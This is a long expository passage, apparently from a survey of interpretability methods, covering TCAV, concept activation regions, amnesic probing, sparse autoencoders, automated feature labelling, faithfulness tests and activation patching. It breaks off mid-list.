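Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to InceptionV1 and the later Inception v3. Many results were unsurprising: red mattered to "fire engine", stripes to "zebra" and huskies to "dogsled". In one layer "dotted" also got a high score for "zebra", but it failed the significance test. Using only 30 pictures per concept, the researchers found that arms mattered to "dumbbell", which is consistent with the earlier example. The networks also associated "apron" with women, although gender was not among their labels.

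The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers could check what each network had learned. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always right for one network and sometimes or always random for the others, so a network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both. The researchers checked which it had learned by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions.

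All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and others on the picture. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. This is encouraging, but captions and cucumbers are easy to tell apart, so the experiment did not test how TCAV handles overlapping concepts.

The researchers also showed heatmaps for these networks to 50 people, who picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But they did not show people TCAV scores for comparison.

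The final test used a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for. For level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to aneurysms that doctors associate with a more severe level. This fits the network's tendency to grade level 1 as level 2.

### The choice of examples

The examples define the concept, so different examples can give a different CAV. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, each from a different collection of labelled photographs. The CAVs usually separated the examples well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two CAVs for the same concept usually pointed in very different directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, their cosine similarity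 averaged only 0.078 and was −0.024 for "rock".

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the collections contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of one and 0.5% of the other. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible, but a user who wants to know how a network behaves in a new hospital may need examples from that hospital.

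The choice of counterexamples also affects how accurate a CAV is and what it tests. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to detect melanoma and fitted CAVs for signs that dermatologists use. With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers were 50% to 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, they were 60% to 75% accurate. The concept being tested also changes, because distinguishing irregular streaks from no streaks is different from distinguishing them from a typical image. CAVs for distractions such as a ruler in the picture were 80% to 90% accurate, so the easiest concepts to test may not be the medically interesting ones.

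### Correlated concepts

If two concepts usually appear together, a CAV for one may also represent the other. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one dataset, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles also came in other colours. They trained a network to detect striped triangles and found high TCAV scores for stripes, triangles and red. But the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not need red to detect them. In a dataset where colour and shape were independent, only stripes and triangles consistently got high scores.

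A CAV can mix concepts even when they never occur together. Each shape in these images had only one colour, but the CAV for red often pointed partly away from those for blue and green, so it represented "red, not blue and not green".

A CAV can also encode a concept's location. If all the example stripes are on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by measuring how large the CAV's entries are at each position in the image. They also used such CAVs deliberately to show that a network trained to find striped triangles on the left was sensitive to stripes there but often not to stripes on the right.

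Comparing the directions of CAVs for related concepts can reveal some of these mixtures. Kim and colleagues also proposed *relative* CAVs, which use rival concepts as the counterexamples. For instance, a CAV trained to separate stripes from dots and meshes is less likely to represent patterns in general. Both methods depend on the user thinking of the right concepts to compare.

In *Concept backpropagation*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) check whether a probe also responds to concepts other than the chosen one, without having to name those concepts first. They search for a small change to the input that raises the probe's output, then look at what changed. In a network that predicts house prices, they probed for the number of bedrooms per person. Raising the probe's output often also increased the total number of rooms, in one case adding 9 rooms but 1.6 bedrooms, so the probe had partly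 learned to detect large homes. With images, adding faint noise can be enough to raise the output, so they restricted the search to changes that a second network could turn into a realistic picture.

### Disagreement between layers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and its results can conflict between layers. In one network trained on artificial shapes, a CAV for crosses had a positive influence on "solid red square" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so the absence of the concept from a layer cannot explain the conflict.

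Nicolson and colleagues argue that CAVs from different layers do not represent the same concept. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations *a*₁ of one layer into the activations *a*₂ of a later one. The layers' CAVs, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are consistent if adding *v*₁ to *a*₁ has the same effect as adding *v*₂ to *a*₂, so that *f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂ for every input. They prove that this requires *f* to be the sum of a linear function and a function whose output stays the same when *v*₁ is added to its input. A network with thresholds is very unlikely to have this form.

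To measure how often the choice of layer changes the conclusion, each pair of a concept and a class was scored from 0, if the layers split evenly, to 1, if they all agree. With four layers, a split of three to one scores 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less.

They recommend testing several layers. If the scores differ between layers, the safest conclusion is that the concept's influence depends on the layer, and averaging them would hide that difference.

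### Concepts without a straight boundary

A CAV exists only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's examples from the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why even a good classifier may have no such boundary for a concept. Suppose a layer of two units gives (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

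They look for a region instead of a direction. For any point *h* in the layer's activation space, they measure its average closeness to the concept's examples and subtract its average closeness to the counterexamples. The result is positive near tigers and zebras and negative near lions and cows. In practice, they use a classifier with curved boundaries to mark out the region more efficiently. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

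Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR with TCAV on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. Their curved classifiers detected concepts more accurately than linear ones, especially in deep layers. They also compared each method's scores with the true share of a class's examples that had the concept. The correlations for digits, heartbeats and birds were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 with TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 with TCAV.

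That comparison is a little unfair to TCAV. The TCAR score estimates the share of a class's members that have a concept, so it should match the true share, whereas TCAV measures whether the class score would rise along the concept's direction. Even if every zebra photograph contained grass, a network that ignores grass should not get a high TCAV score for it. Regions are a better way to test whether a concept is present, but a high TCAR score does not show whether the network uses it.

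### Directions that follow distractors

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the examples, which need not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose stripes add 1 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2, while the photograph's brightness adds an equal amount to both units, and this amount varies between photographs. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels out brightness and separates the examples perfectly, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1), even though stripes change the activations in the direction (1, 0).

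This can reverse a TCAV score. If the zebra score is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂, stripes raise it by 1. But the derivative along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose *pattern-based CAVs*, which avoid this problem. A pattern-based CAV is the average activation of examples with the concept minus that of examples without it. In the illustration, the effects of brightness cancel if both groups are equally bright on average, which leaves (1, 0).

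To test this, they added artefacts to medical images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and compared each CAV with the change the artefact caused. They did the same for body parts in artificial images of birds. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true change than ordinary CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network. In the bird images, one part defined each class, so the networks had to use it. Pattern-based CAVs reached the strongest possible TCAV result in all three networks tested, while ordinary CAVs did so in only one.

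The more accurate direction also helped correct networks that relied on the artefact. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty for using the artefact's direction. In VGG-16, the share of LRP relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern-based CAV, but only to 54% at best with ordinary CAVs.

Ordinary CAVs are still better at deciding whether a concept is present in an image, because that is what the classifier learned to do. Pattern-based CAVs also don't separate correlated concepts. If the striped photographs are brighter on average, the difference between the averages will include brightness too.

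### Removing the information

TCAV estimates the effect of moving the activations slightly towards a concept. Amnesic probing removes the concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fit a linear probe for the concept, then remove the probe's direction from the activations. If *w* is that direction, with length 1, each activation *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*. They repeat both steps on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

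Removing any direction usually changes a network's behaviour a little, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They studied the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words in a sentence. The table gives the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
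|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

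Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. Probes identified them far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict a hidden word instead, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point, so it may make some use of them.

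The evidence that BERT uses a concept is strongest for the 12 parts of speech, because removing random directions did much less damage. When the researchers gave BERT the correct part of speech again and retrained its output layer, its accuracy recovered. The evidence is much weaker for grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

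The finding that a probe's accuracy need not match a property's importance is based on only these six properties. That is too few to rule out a relationship between accuracy and importance, though phrase boundaries would still be an exception to it.

Amnesic probing can still understate or overstate how much a network relies on a property. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so the network might continue to use the same information in another form. Each removed direction may also carry correlated information, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the property itself.

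### Probes in large language models

Linear probes remain common in research on large language models, partly because sparse autoencoders have not consistently beaten simple linear methods at detecting concepts, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes. But the best layer to probe is harder to predict than in an image classifier. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that accuracy often peaks in the middle layers, and that the exact layer varies with the model and the concept. A likely reason for the middle-layer peak is that the last layers prepare the next token and may discard information not needed for it.

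*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that tested for the concept of truth by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes worked best in the early to middle layers. The article concludes that these layers are where the model determines whether a statement is true. This goes further than the evidence, which shows only that the layers contain information about truth, not that the model uses it.

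A model can fail to use an answer that its activations contain. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a language model had chosen the wrong value from a list. The probe recovered the right value from the final layer in 73.9% of these cases, 37 times as often as guessing would.

Conversely, a model may still use information that a probe cannot detect. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify the current token best in the earliest layers, but that the token's influence may persist in later layers, where the probes are less accurate.

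Researchers increasingly report both whether a model encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, for example, found directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France". It then subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now preferred "Germany". In Qwen3 14B, the gap between encoding and use was widest for animals and other organisms, where the directions identified the right category 80% of the time but these edits succeeded only 12% of the time. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

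Two controls make these results more convincing. Shuffling the category labels at test time reduced accuracy from at least 74% to under 2%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions the method found produced the intended change 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

The study also includes a result where averages did worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from average activations changed the answer 16% of the time, compared with 35% for directions from a linear classifier. The classifier had an advantage because its training data included some of the test examples. Still, pattern-based CAVs may not do better on every model and task.

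In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard to arithmetic in three language models released by 2024. They test whether a concept can be read from the model's activations, whether those activations form a particular shape (such as a helix), whether the shape is specific to that concept, and whether changing it affects the answer.

The third test checks whether the evidence for a concept comes from a correlated one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit, 1, might be detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts in advance, removed their directions, and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. If it did not, they counted the shape as inherited from a related concept.

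Of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, 89% were readable. Ownership could be tested for 1,330 results, of which 81% had inherited shapes and only 46 passed all four tests. The standard is deliberately hard to meet, and a concept that the model builds by simply adding up related ones fails it by definition. Inherited shapes affected the model's answer about as often as the others. A model can therefore depend on a direction that a probe finds, even when the probe's label is wrong.

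## Finding concepts without a list drawn up in advance

Network Dissection and TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought to label. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. Someone studying how a network recognises basketball would probably test for the ball. When Ghorbani and colleagues derived the concepts from Inception v3's activations, the players' jerseys mattered most. They then checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

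Methods of this kind search a network's activations for patterns that recur, and leave the naming until afterwards.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), examines one class at a time:

1. Take about 50 images of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The different sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures.
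2. Enlarge each segment to the size the network accepts, run it through the network, and record the activations of a late layer.
3. Cluster the segments whose activations are close together, and discard those far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of examples of one concept, and compute its TCAV score for the class.

For "police van", the tyres and the police lettering had high scores, while the asphalt did not. The researchers also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly. For example, it labelled a few patches of striped skin as "zebra", even though they didn't form the shape of an animal.

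Thirty people then tried to spot the odd one out among six image segments. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But they evidently agreed less on what the segments showed. When they described a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

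ACE also discards rare patterns by design. If grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, there are too few grass segments to form a cluster. This keeps the clusters tidy, but it would also remove a Clever Hans cue that appears in only a few images.

### Splitting activations into parts

A segment can belong to only one of ACE's clusters, even if it shows two things. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), avoid this by describing each piece of an image as a sum of concepts:

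1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including any it gets wrong.
2. Take random crops of them and record the activations of one layer, which must not be negative. Each crop becomes one row of a matrix *A*.
3. Find two smaller matrices without negative entries, *U* and *W*, that make *UW*ᵀ as close as possible to *A*. Each column of *W* is the direction of one concept, and each row of *U* gives the strengths of the concepts in one crop.
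4. Multiply the strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1 and see how the class score varies. A concept's importance is the share of this variation that it causes, alone or in combination with other concepts.
5. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. This splits the concept into narrower ones.
6. Draw a separate heatmap for each concept in an image.

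Suppose a layer has three units, and "grass" has the direction (1, 1, 0) and "sky" has (0, 1, 1). A crop with the activation (2, 3, 1) is then 2 × grass + 1 × sky, whereas clustering would assign it to only one of them. Ruling out negative numbers means concepts can only add to one another, so a crop can't be described as "three parts landscape minus one part sky".

In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap only marked an area of the picture, but CRAFT's results suggested that the network had detected dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

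Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people anticipate a network's answers. Participants saw images along with the network's predictions and an explanation, and then predicted its answers for new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped:

| Task | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with heatmaps |
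|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Kinds of leaf | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In the last session of the husky task, people with CRAFT's explanations predicted 95.5% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without any. This result is impressive, but the network had a bias for participants to discover, which is the easiest case for a method that names concepts. CRAFT's advantage was tiny on leaves, and on foxes people with any of the concept explanations did worse than people with no explanation.

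In a separate test of whether the narrower concepts from step 5 are easier to recognise, 73 volunteers tried to spot the odd one out of five crops. The success rate rose from 61% to 67% among people with no background in computer vision. It rose from 70% to 75% among machine-learning experts, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT need a class to explain, but a language model produces text, not one of a few hundred labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a single dictionary of directions, called features, for everything a layer represents. It has two parts:

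- The *encoder* turns an activation *h* into a list of strengths, *z* = max(0, *Eh* + *b*), with one entry per feature. Most entries should be zero.
- The *decoder* rebuilds the activation from the strengths, *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*. Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature.

Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* over millions of activations to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *zₘ*).

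The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rebuilt activation moves away from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. Both descriptions give zero reconstruction loss, but the penalty is 2.8λ using two features and 2λ using one, so training favours the single feature. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

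The penalty also pushes feature strengths below their true values. If the SAE assigns the third feature a strength of *s*, the total loss is (*s* − 2)² + λ*s*, which is lowest at *s* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, that is 1.95, slightly below the true value of 2. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features or by learning a threshold for each one.

Inactive features are also easy to misread. If the first two directions stand for "red" and "round", the sparser description sets both to zero, although the activation contains as much of them as before. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore warns against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. In a common failure called absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader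 one on some inputs where both apply.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether it finds concepts. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description of the activations will also use the directions the network itself uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly missed the rare directions, which a person would be least likely to think of.

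### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

SAEs became popular in 2023 through two studies of small language models: *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which examined a single-layer model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). According to Korznikov and colleagues, the features these studies found included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

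In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. For comparison, each layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model produces 2,304 numbers per token.

### How a language model labels a feature

Nobody can label a million features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini is given up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description as its label. A second copy of the model is then given the label and 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that do not. It predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the label's score. In a variant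 called fuzzing, certain words in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those words activated the feature.

Testing a label on new passages matters because the label can fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly and fail on the rest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that separated examples connected with Italy from others with an AUC of 0.99, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

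Suppose, for example, that the 15 passages that activate a feature most strongly are all about Italian scientists, so the feature is labeled "names of researchers". The label is then tested on 100 new passages (all numbers here are invented). Of the 50 that activate the feature, 20 mention researchers and 30 are about Italian towns and food. Of the 50 that don't, 5 mention researchers from other countries. The label correctly predicts whether the feature activates for 20 + 45 = 65 passages, so its score is 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

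However, labels that are too broad can still pass, as they can for image units. If the label were "Europe" and only 4 of the 50 random passages mentioned Europe, it would score 96%. The test would need passages about France or Spain to expose the mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate the evidence for a label as weak if it rests on selected examples, moderate if the label predicts unseen ones, and stronger only if the label also correctly excludes near misses like these.

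Even a label that passes a test may be accurate only for the kind of text tested. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

A dictionary's average score can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's features each detect one rare pair of words, while a few unintelligible features account for nearly all of the reconstruction of the activations. Such a dictionary would have an excellent average score. They recommend also weighting each feature by how often it is active.

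### Comparisons with plain probes

By early 2025, several groups were asking whether SAEs do anything useful that simpler methods cannot. A linear probe is an obvious alternative when researchers already know which concept to look for.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would improve results on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples. They imitated a user who picks whichever method does best on a validation set and then applies it to new data, and compared this user's results with and without SAE probes among the options.

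Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the user's options did not improve performance on average. With plenty of data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when there were few examples, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected them to be most useful in those cases. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than a plain probe.

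Some earlier successes of SAE probes may have been due to weak baselines. When SAE probes could use every token in a passage and ordinary probes could use only the last one, SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets. When ordinary probes could also use every token, that figure dropped to 8.7%.

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported similar results on detecting harmful requests, a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes on a Gemma 2 chat model's activations for 4,046 requests, some disguised with "jailbreaks" (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

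A plain linear probe was almost perfect on this test set, with an AUC above 0.99. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the activations as rebuilt by the original SAE scored 0.048 lower on the new requests than with the real activations.

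After this and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though they did not call SAEs useless. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, about Kantamneni and colleagues' study, also says that some future form of SAE may be useful.

### Good labels from random networks

Another criticism concerns the label scores themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models after replacing all the models' weights with random numbers. These randomized models have learned nothing, so their features cannot reflect learned concepts. Yet in the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the features' label scores were about as high as in the trained version. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher.

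The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word the same way each time. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to label, whether or not the network has learned anything about rivers. In a control where every token received new random numbers each time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

The features themselves differed, though. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs.

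Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The labels for this SAE's features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The constraint still lets a feature move substantially towards a useful direction. If *r* is the random starting direction and *v* is a useful direction at right angles to it, the feature can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*v*, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *v*.

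Completely fixed random directions are therefore a fairer test. With them, the best single feature for a concept detected it with 70% accuracy, the same as in a normal SAE (guessing would give 50%). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match any concept by luck. But the SAE with random directions explained much less of the variance (0.58 against 0.85 in one comparison). It also scored worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. Training seems to improve the directions, though detection tests don't show it.

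Some newer studies include such controls from the start. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its selected features with 20 randomly chosen active features and with probes on the full activation.

### Discovery instead of detection

Defenders of SAEs reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind results that even a perfect SAE might not beat a plain probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE had found the right concepts.

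Marks prefers tests in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had run such a test on a classifier of short biographies that relied on gender. They switched off the gender-related features, without needing data in which gender did not predict the correct answer. Someone later got good results just by deleting gendered words. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that SAEs could help where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common in practice, since people willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead.

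SAEs have helped find problems nobody was looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones very well. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the data before running the comparison, and the correction helped the plain probes too.

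Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI's passages more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find the cue with an ordinary probe, by running it over a large collection of text and looking at what activated it most. The SAE's advantage is that it splits several cues into separate features, whereas a probe mixes them into one direction. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can't help someone who hasn't yet decided what to look for.

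Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend using a probe for a known target, and suggest considering an SAE when a reusable set of features would help with discovery or with many different questions. For controlling a model, they also advise trying simple directions first. In a 2026 comparison of methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, directions from average activations scored 84.5, while the same technique applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

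Successful control does not prove that the network normally uses a feature, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that can be illustrated with two units. Suppose unit 1 tracks a concept but the next layer ignores it, while unit 2 affects the answer but is always zero on real inputs. An input with the concept gives (2, 0), and one without it gives (0, 0). The direction (1, 1) has a strength of 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. Adding this direction to the second input's activation until its strength is also 2 gives (1, 1). Unit 2 is now active and the answer changes, although the network never uses this route on real inputs.

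### Whether the concepts account for the answer

If an explanation lists the concepts behind a prediction and how much each one matters, a reader should be able to work out the prediction from the list. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), turned this into a test for image networks. For each class, they multiply each concept's strength by its importance, add up the results, and compare the total with the network's score.

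Suppose an explanation of "zebra" lists stripes with strength 2 and importance 3, and grass with strength 1 and importance 0.5. The predicted score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. If the network's actual score is 2, the explanation describes the network's output poorly, even if the concepts look sensible.

Earlier tests were more lenient. One of them rebuilt the activation from the concepts and passed it back through the network's last layer, so the importance scores had no effect on the result. Kumar and Ahuja showed this by taking a perfect explanation from the network's own weights and replacing its importance scores with random numbers. The error on the earlier test was still zero. On their own measure, which runs from 0 (identical class probabilities) to 1 (no overlap), the error rose from 0 to 0.862, and it was 0.883 when the concepts were random too.

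They then tested seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts photographs into about 100 kinds of object. SAEs did best, but their error was still 0.195, meaning that about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. CRAFT's error was 0.878, almost the same as a random explanation's.

CRAFT's explanations could get the probabilities badly wrong and still help people predict a network's answers, because participants in the husky test only had to choose between two animals. CRAFT's totals also put the network's chosen class first for 90.6% of the images, compared with 1.3% for random explanations. The test of these totals is somewhat unfair to CRAFT, which finds its concepts in images of one class and measures importance as a share of variation, not as a number to multiply by.

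Adding more concepts did not reliably help. CRAFT improved little or got worse, while SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated. The test works only on a network's last layer, where a single linear step turns the activations into the scores. Most SAEs for language models describe middle layers, and Kumar and Ahuja leave extending the test to those layers for future work.

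## Translating activations into text

The label of a sparse autoencoder's feature is a short phrase about one direction. To understand a whole activation, a reader has to combine the labels of all the active features. Since 2024, researchers have tried a more direct method, in which they put the activation into a language model and have that model describe it in sentences.

### Patching an activation into another prompt

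The simplest version needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, move an activation from one run of a language model into another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and record the last token's activation in one layer.
2. Write a target prompt that invites a description. Theirs listed three names, each followed by a short description, and ended with the placeholder "x".
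3. Run the model on the target prompt, but replace the activation of "x" in a chosen layer with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue the text.

The target prompt doesn't mention Diana, so anything the model writes about her must come from the activation or from the model's weights. In Vicuna 13B, activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits only the word "Wales". Layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 produced text about Diana herself, including her dates. The model apparently combines the words of the name over several layers. A probe with a fixed list of answers probably couldn't have shown this.

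However, the layers after the patch can add information. Suppose the target prompt is "The capital of x is" and the activation encodes only "France". The later layers can supply "Paris" from what they learned in training, so the answer does not show that "Paris" was in the activation.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared patching with linear probes on 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive. Patching was significantly more accurate on six tasks and significantly less accurate on one. But the comparison favours patching. The probe could predict only answers that appeared in its training examples, and most companies have different chief executives, so its accuracy on that task was 5.0%, compared with 47.8% for patching. Patching was also scored as correct if the answer appeared in the first 20 tokens for any target layer, while the probe was scored on a single prediction.

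### Training a model to answer questions

A language model normally receives words, so an activation from a middle layer is an unfamiliar input. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses this by training a model on activations paired with questions and answers.

Nobody knows in general what an activation encodes, so the researchers have to create cases where they do know. They give the target model an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and record its activations during a conversation. Another language model writes questions whose answers follow from the instruction, for example about the assistant's tone. Barez and colleagues point out that it is unclear how well a model trained on such cases generalises to other activations.

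Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalisation with more varied training. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights, and it answers questions about the activations in its prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues' dataset;
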